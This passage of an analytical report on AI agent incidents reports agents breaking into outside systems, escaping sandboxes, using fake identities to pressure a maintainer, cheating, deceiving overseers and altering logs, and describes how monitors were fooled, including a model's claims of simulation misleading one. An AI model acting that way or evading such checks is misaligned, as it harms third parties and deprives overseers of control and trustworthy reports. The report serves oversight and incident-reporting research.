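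The searches also shared methods. Both used an AI model to examine transcripts, and both looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet. An incident that is hard to find one way is then likely to be hard to find the other way too, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 incidents. Ten are easy, and each search has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other ten are hard, and each search finds them 10% of the time. On average, each search finds nine incidents, and about 6.5 of them appear in both. The formula then gives

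9 × 9 / 6.5 ≈ 12

so eight of the 20 incidents would be missing from the estimate. Searches can also be dependent in the opposite way. If a team deliberately looks where it hasn't looked before, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. Anthropic's wider search did cover new ground, but it went over the old ground as well, so four is best treated as a minimum.

### When a clean search is good evidence

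Like an empty log, a search that finds nothing is strong evidence only if it would probably have caught an incident. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contain at least one more case this serious. If the wider search had a 90% chance of finding such a case, finding none lowers that probability to 9%. If the search had only a 50% chance of finding one, the probability falls only to 33%.

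The first stage probably had a high chance of detecting break-ins like the known four. Each of those runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and a model that spends hours attacking a company over the internet will leave web addresses throughout the transcript. The second stage is harder to trust because Claude had to recognize that what it was reading was harmful.

Anthropic's test of a new monitor shows how that can fail. The monitor checks past transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. Anthropic ran it on the three incidents from July and found that it would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, the case whose behaviour worries the company most. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When researchers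 removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem. The monitor would have caught the research model's break-in, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. A team could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate anything either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

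The wider search found the Mythos 5 incident even though Claude did the reviewing there too, but Anthropic already knew about that incident. Planting copies of its transcript with a different target and excuse would be a better test of the search.

METR, which was preparing to examine Anthropic's transcripts, had also checked its own evaluations. On 31 August, it announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update (METR, 2026). Anthropic's July search had seemed thorough until August, and outsiders can't tell how strong METR's evidence is without knowing what it scanned and how.

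### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's researchers were at first too ready to accept what the models wrote. Claude had been told that there was no internet access and had repeatedly described the systems it found as part of a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude believed this. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the software and arrangements around the model.

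By the end of August, Anthropic had also seen two problems in the models. They seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed both problems and conceded that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Two experiments with Mythos 5 supported the change. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without any context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident. The researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that its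 target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message told it outright that the system was live on the public internet.

Anthropic also revised the most hopeful part of its July report. It had noted that its newest model, the research model, stopped on its own when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic treated this as a sign of progress, though it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. When researchers reran parts of that transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

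The setup around the models still mattered, because the incidents would not have happened with the connection closed, and telling a model that it has no internet access gives it a reason to doubt what it sees. But the revised explanation affects where else an organization should look. Closing the connection is enough if that was the only problem, but if a model tends to explain away signs that it is doing harm, similar behaviour could appear in work unrelated to security. In simulated coding tasks that could not be completed inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, while a later version, Mythos 5.1, almost never did.

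### The UK tests and their much higher rate

In the same week that Anthropic was notifying victims, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The exercise involved seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs, in which agents targeted real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

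AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic had. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The early detection was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the agents. An agent that misbehaved over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it.

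AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so any absence of recorded incidents in those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was acceptable.

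The 10 runs at AISI are 8% of its total, while Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The rate at AISI looks roughly 1,900 times as high, but the two records measure different things.

| | Anthropic's July search | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake in some runs | Open on purpose in all runs |
| What counted | Break-ins to real systems | Any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts |
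| Tasks | Many different evaluations | One exercise on two simulated networks |
| Review | Search by an AI agent, which missed some transcripts | All 122 runs, by software and experts |

Internet access probably makes the largest difference. A model in a sealed environment cannot attack an outside company, even if inclined to, so those runs do not count as exposure. If only 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had a working connection, the rate among them would be 0.6% instead of 0.004%. Anthropic has not published how many runs had one, which may be why Lemieux and Abouzeid find a usable count of exposure only in AISI's report.

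The instructions differed too. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems Claude was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, which also had a model in the UK tests, AISI's prompt listed the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, AISI also set up the task incorrectly, so the agent concluded that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise.

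AISI's figures are more useful for comparing models, because all the models faced the same exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each, which is too few to show that any of them is safe. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One agent's misbehaviour could have led to unsanctioned actions in several runs.

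### Traces in public archives

Anthropic and AISI searched records of their own tests, while the research group Transluce looked for AI agents in public data. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of a security service that scans web pages on request. Agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The researchers traced this activity back to at least 6 March 2026, two months or more before the Hugging Face break-in and two other incidents already reported. Less certain signs go back to November 2025.

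In May and June, agents also tried three times to hack organizations that publish data, including an Australian government site, and failed each time. Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive. It reported two more crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Canada's national archives, and much aggressive probing of other government sites. It reported no case of agents obtaining non-public information. The harm therefore seems to have been slight, but no developer had disclosed these incidents, which outsiders found in public archives.

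Identifying who ran an agent is harder with such archives than with a developer's own transcripts, but the archives don't depend on which transcripts a company kept, how it searched them or what it decided to publish. That makes them a much better second sample for capture-recapture than another search by the same company. If OpenAI published a list of the outside sites it knows its agents probed, researchers could check how many of the cases traced to OpenAI in public archives appear on it. If half were missing, OpenAI's own search probably missed about half of the incidents of that kind. The comparison wouldn't cover agents that reached their targets directly, because they would have left no trace in these archives.

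## How AI developers use "no evidence of misbehavior" in risk assessments

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. A month later, before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the break-in, the company argued in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that the finished model was safe enough to use. The report accurately stated that Anthropic's security monitoring had detected no incident that could "conceivably be related" to an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal, meaning a goal its developer would not want it to have.

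The report is about sabotage, which Anthropic defines as a model using its access within an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible". The January break-in does not fit the definition well, so its discovery in August did not refute that conclusion. The discovery does show that an honest statement that nothing was detected can leave out significant incidents.

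### Where Anthropic relied on a quiet record

Anthropic first considered the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Customers had used it so widely, including for high-stakes work, that Anthropic reasoned warning signs would probably have appeared if the model had been consistently pursuing a misaligned goal. Anthropic had seen none. Because Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability, Anthropic thought it was very unlikely to have such a goal either.

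Other evidence supported this. Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of outside researchers were working full-time to find serious misbehaviour in its released models. Its own researchers had tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a coherent or well-hidden bad goal. They also ran an automated audit of Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, using a method that had found seven of ten odd behaviours planted in an older model.

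Anthropic acknowledged that a model might do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught. Its record would look the same as a safe model's, so the lack of incidents couldn't distinguish the two. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for current models because it expected clumsier failures to come first and serve as a warning. That argument depends on someone recognizing those failures.

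Anthropic also used the lack of observed misbehaviour by Opus 4.5 to support its tests of Opus 4.6, many of which were run or scored by Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. If Anthropic had overlooked misbehaviour by Opus 4.5, it would have had less reason to trust both that model and the tests of Opus 4.6.

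Anthropic monitored customers' use least closely, with no monitoring aimed at sabotage, and relied on people to report problems. It expected affected users to report a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July give some reason to doubt this, since neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything.

### From 10,000 flags to 20 transcripts

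Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Code, the tool through which its models could most often take consequential actions. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. Each check included the whole session up to that point, so the monitor covered more than 10% of all actions. If Anthropic sampled each action independently, a session with 20 actions had an 88% chance of being checked at least once.

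The monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second AI model then removed common false alarms, and software summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, roughly one for every 500 flags. Anthropic reported that neither the monitor nor the company's employees had found any action in real use that would significantly contribute to any of the eight routes to catastrophe the company had considered.

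Anthropic had tested the monitor on planted cases. It caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, all 37 in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 from another group of researchers. It also caught all five cases that researchers had made by editing real sessions. Those five most resemble real use, but a monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would catch all five about 5% of the time.

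Anthropic ran these tests only on the first stage, not on the filter that removes false alarms or on the whole process. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of incidents in the sessions it checks, the filter keeps 80% of those, and the researcher recognizes half of the remaining ones from their summaries. The researcher would then recognize only 36% of the incidents in the checked sessions.

Anthropic argued that even a low detection rate can be enough, because most of the routes to harm it considered require a model to misbehave repeatedly or carry out complicated plans. Catching a few attempts would prompt a search for the others. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one alert. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence against repeated misbehaviour than against rare misbehaviour, and Anthropic assumed that rare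 forms might exist undiscovered. Repetition raises the chance of detection less if the monitor misjudges the same kind of action every time.

Some misbehaviour might leave nothing for a monitor to flag. Anthropic concedes that a model could deliberately do poor safety research without writing that it was doing so, and that the result could look like an ordinary mistake. For this risk, Anthropic relied mostly on its tests of the model's goals and rated monitoring as a weak safeguard.

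The clean result also depended on which failures counted. Before release, Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 send unauthorized emails and aggressively acquire authentication tokens. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe, which is a sensible use of limited time. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in April, with a token it had gone looking for, also ran on Opus 4.6. Companies that judge an agent by its developer's risk report should know that the report doesn't cover accidents of this size, which fall short of a global catastrophe.

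### What METR made of the same record

METR reviewed Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report, asked the company to clarify more than two dozen points, and agreed with the overall conclusion. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities.

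Those weeks are good evidence against dangers that appear quickly and in public, but weak evidence against hidden flaws in code, which may do no harm for months. METR also declined to take strong reassurance from Opus 4.5's longer record, because the two models differed too much in scale and training.

METR had also seen misbehaviour itself while measuring the length of tasks the models could complete. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It pointed to other examples that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its main set of tests for misaligned behaviour, had not caught. METR thought there might be more, and said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests. One of its worries was that a model may recognize a test and behave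 better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that five had initially said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR did not know how much pressure they had felt. If Anthropic followed up only with employees who had given these answers, the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it.

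METR recommended raising the coverage of Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%. Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR then dropped two of its significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advises readers to use its review of the original. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point.

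### Four companies and 44 incidents

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

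METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed the risk of a rogue deployment by examining what agents could do, whether they might attempt one and how good the safeguards were. It did not treat the lack of a known case as proof that one was impossible, but its assessment of motive relied partly on a lack of reported cases. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to, but METR was "not aware" of any taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

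METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but it can include only cases that METR found itself or learned about from others. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and only two came privately from the participating companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI post, and none from Google or Meta. Ranking the companies by their number of cases would therefore penalize Anthropic for publishing more detail.

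None of the agents on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if companies had applied it. The lack of such tampering on the list is weaker evidence about agents in general, because a case with erased evidence would be less likely to get onto the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. By October, it was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure (summarized in the updates to METR (2026)).

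The terms of the project made it harder to interpret what the report leaves out. A company could withdraw without an announcement until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. Companies could also redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that the need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

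METR had better evidence about monitoring. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they need to reason in words to do hard tasks. So the absence of known power-seeking is more meaningful where a company reads its agents' reasoning.

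### OpenAI's empty category

OpenAI had much higher monitoring coverage than Anthropic. In March 2026, it said it used its most capable models to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. These models read everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI was deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

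Suppose there were 20 million runs. If the monitor caught every case of scheming, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the scheming rate at about one in 6.7 million runs. If it caught only 1% of cases, the bound would be about one in 67,000, or some 300 cases in the five months. The detection rate therefore matters far more than whether coverage is 99% or 99.9%.

As evidence that its monitor works, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so these cases were probably among the easier ones to find. The comparison would leave out an agent that hid its intentions well enough to fool employees. Deliberate tests are more informative if OpenAI also counts the attempts that raised no alert. According to METR, employees of METR and Redwood Research finished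 a three-week test of OpenAI's system in October and found several new vulnerabilities.

| Claim | Activity watched | Planted or known cases caught | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no action found that would contribute significantly to catastrophic sabotage | At least 10% of edits and commands in Claude Code for most staff; no sabotage monitoring of customers | 91% to 100% by the first stage; later stages untested | Good for complex plans, poor for deliberately weak work |
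| METR: not aware of egregious long-term power-seeking | METR's own tests, public documents and what four companies shared | Monitors of varying quality; a researcher fooled some of them | Good if monitors read the agent's reasoning |
| IT Brief UK, on OpenAI: no alerts at the highest severity | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Every case that employees reported | Good if the agent reasons openly about its aims |

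The 99.9% figure also applied only to coding agents, not to tests like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Someone deciding in March how far to trust OpenAI's agents could easily have assumed the figure covered all their uses.

### What changed after July

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's individual claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. Raising the rating is a sensible response to learning that detection may be poor, even if nobody has found the feared behaviour.

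Much of the August argument depended on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledged that if this was wrong, many of its other claims would fail too. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model skilled at acting covertly might recognize. He also shares Casar's doubt that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour on its own.

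The report also disclosed that contractors had used Anthropic's models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. They had 133 million such exchanges over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its February rating for part of the biological weapons risk, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A filter that is off raises no alerts, so an absence of alerts from those exchanges was not evidence that the contractors had used the models safely.

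Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic announced new security measures, including real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training (eSecurity Planet, *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, set new rules for outside testers and planned an independent review with METR.

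Incidents had taken months to discover, and real-time monitoring should shorten that time. Whether it also finds more incidents depends on how well the monitors recognize them. Casar had already asked Anthropic for evidence that did not come from transcripts. Network records, for example, could have shown that Mythos 5 was on the internet, regardless of what it wrote.

In September, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside its limits. These tests make the same failure easier to catch if it recurs. Anthropic says that finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult, and that monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance.

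### A release stopped by tests

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI acted on test results rather than waiting for the model to harm a customer.

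Anthropic had earlier observed that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission, but released the model because it did not think this behaviour would lead to catastrophe. The two companies' decisions show that a test affects an organization's risk tolerance only if some result would make the organization stop. They don't show that OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic, because the two models may have differed in how badly they behaved.

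The summer's incidents may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The decision came only two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made the company stricter about test results it would once have accepted. Such caution tends to fade, so a similar decision in a year with fewer incidents would be better evidence that test results alone can stop a release.

Written limits would make such a decision easier to check. In February, Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions, such as if an audited model attempted an egregious and unexpected act of sabotage, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a sensitive setting. Mowshowitz expects companies to change their thresholds if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, but to hold back an obviously risky model even if it crosses none. If that is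 right, outsiders will learn more from what companies do with borderline models than from the thresholds.

GPT-6.1 Astra's failures also show that the tests can detect at least some problems, which would be hard to know if no model had ever failed them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its passing the same tests would be weaker evidence of safety if developers had repeatedly adjusted the model until it passed. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR had recommended that developers set aside some tests and never use them to improve a model, so that a good result is less likely to reflect practice on the test.

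## Incident reporting rules and databases for AI

The public record of AI incidents consists mostly of news coverage. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project, has collected it since November 2020. Anyone can submit a published account of an event, and editors decide whether it describes harm or a near miss involving an AI system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the AIID the most comprehensive collection of its kind. By October 2025 the database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year.

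The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies more on software. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news articles, picks out those that seem to describe harm or danger from AI, and groups articles about the same event. The monitor can find events that nobody would bother to submit by hand, but only if a news outlet has covered them.

An event therefore has to meet more conditions to enter these databases than to enter a company's own log. Someone has to notice it and make it public, and a journalist has to find it interesting. Replit's deletion of a customer's database met these conditions easily because the customer posted about it on X. The January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not have appeared in either database before Anthropic disclosed it in September. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 agent incidents for their study and warn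 that disclosure determined which ones they could include.

### What CSET learned from press reports

Hoffmann mainly used the AIID to find out how AI causes harm. CSET derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases, and Hoffmann then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which is unintended harm from using a system in a particular setting.

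Press reports suit this purpose because one well-documented case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. They are much weaker evidence of how common each mechanism is. Hoffmann acknowledges that the database overrepresents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. An entry may also cover either a single event or a news story about several events.

The study also includes a less careful claim, that a recent surge in incidents suggests current prevention may be falling short. The AIID added about 30 incidents a month in 2025, up from roughly 20 a month before. But people also used AI far more in 2025, and journalists wrote about it more, so the count could have risen even if AI had become safer per use.

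The same problem affects Hoffmann's finding that the risk of harm is only weakly related to how capable a model is. Many recorded harms involve simple systems built for one purpose, but some of those systems have made decisions about millions of people. Without knowing how often each system was used, we can't compare their risk with that of newer models. The cases do support the narrower point that rules limited to models trained with a lot of computing power will miss some harm.

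### Who has to report, and how soon

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company that only uses a model, as PocketOS did, does not have to report incidents, though any member of the public may do so.

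The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or injury caused by unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

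The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most coding agents do not fall into the high-risk category. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

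| Law | Deadline for reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
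| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The US deadlines depend on detection, as does the one in the federal rule on cyberattacks. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

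### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions because it came from OpenAI's internal runs and seems to have done little damage. SB 53's first three definitions don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth comes closer, because agents got around OpenAI's controls and a few tried to alter logs, but they were mostly trying to fool the software that scored them. Lawyers could also argue about whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" such behaviour. California concluded that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York's law would probably give the same result.

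EU rules are less clear on whether the incident must be reported. Their definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which is hard to apply to four copied code repositories. But the voluntary code sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in at another company might qualify. The reporting duty also applies to models on the EU market, and it is arguable whether that includes the unreleased research model behind most of the activity.

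The OECD's definition is much broader. It includes harm to property even if the harm isn't serious, and a second category, "hazard", covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The break-in was at least a hazard. It also meets the AIID's criteria because it was a near miss that received plenty of press coverage.

If the agents had stopped a week earlier, after taking over OpenAI's internal software service, that would also have been a hazard by the OECD's definition. But the OECD's monitor would have found it only if OpenAI or an employee had told the press. No US law would have required a report, so the event might have left no record outside the company.

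Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. A summary that lists no incidents would not show that developers kept control of their agents in 2026. Readers will be unable to check the individual reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

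SB 53 was meant to give lawmakers better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants a stronger law. In November the state published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

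### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything they think was unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation but will usually waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the past five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it, especially if a controller may have noticed.

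Even with this protection, the number of reports doesn't show how often accidents or near misses happen. The FAA knows how many flights take off, but nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report, and that share can change. As in hospitals, a rise in reports may only mean that people are reporting more of their mistakes. NASA tells users to treat the counts as minimums. The reports are useful mainly for what they describe, such as a confusing runway sign that several pilots have misread.

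The confidentiality of aviation incident reports would be hard to copy for AI. There are so many pilots that removing a name usually hides who filed a report. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify OpenAI even if editors removed identifying details, as NASA does for aviation reports.

Aviation also differs in protecting individuals who report, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the duty to report on companies. An engineer who disagrees with a decision to continue a test may want to report it without the company's approval. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But companies that test models for developers get no protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although these testers may be the first outsiders to see an agent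 misbehave.

### Finding out why an agent did it

Press reports usually contain too little information to explain an agent's behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that divides the causes of incidents into three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted.

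In the deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, the full-access token was a contextual factor, and the agent's decision to delete a storage volume without checking what it held was a cognitive error. If training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available route, that would be a system factor.

Ezell and colleagues want developers and companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to give investigators access on request so that they can test such explanations. Existing databases rarely contain an agent's written reasoning, because submission is voluntary and the reasoning can be sensitive.

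The framework's three categories describe an agent better than the organization around it. A widely used scheme for classifying the causes of aviation accidents has four levels, two of which cover supervision and the wider organization. The agent framework has no separate category for the advice on 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue, so an investigator could explain every action the agents took and still leave out the decision that let them continue for another two weeks.

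The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called on developers to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix would work.

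Investigators need more than a transcript to answer those questions. METR wants them to be able to run the models, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. They might even retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour goes away. Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 incident changed partly because of reruns, which supports the request to run the models.

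METR and Redwood Research's August investigation at OpenAI fell short of this proposal because it could not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. An investigation that the developer can limit may still establish what the agents did, but it is poorly suited to explaining why the developer let them continue.

### Counting near misses and runs

Neither California nor New York requires an incident report to include the number of runs a developer carried out. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. Two developers that each reported three incidents would look equally safe even if one had run its agents a thousand times as often.

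Developers could report the total number of runs together with near misses, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it published 10 runs with unsanctioned actions out of 122. But aviation shows that knowing the exposure is not enough. Developers would also need to report the share of runs they reviewed and the share of planted incidents that their reviews caught. If k is the number of near misses found, n the number of runs, c the share reviewed and d the share of near misses that review catches, then

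estimated rate = k / (n × c × d)

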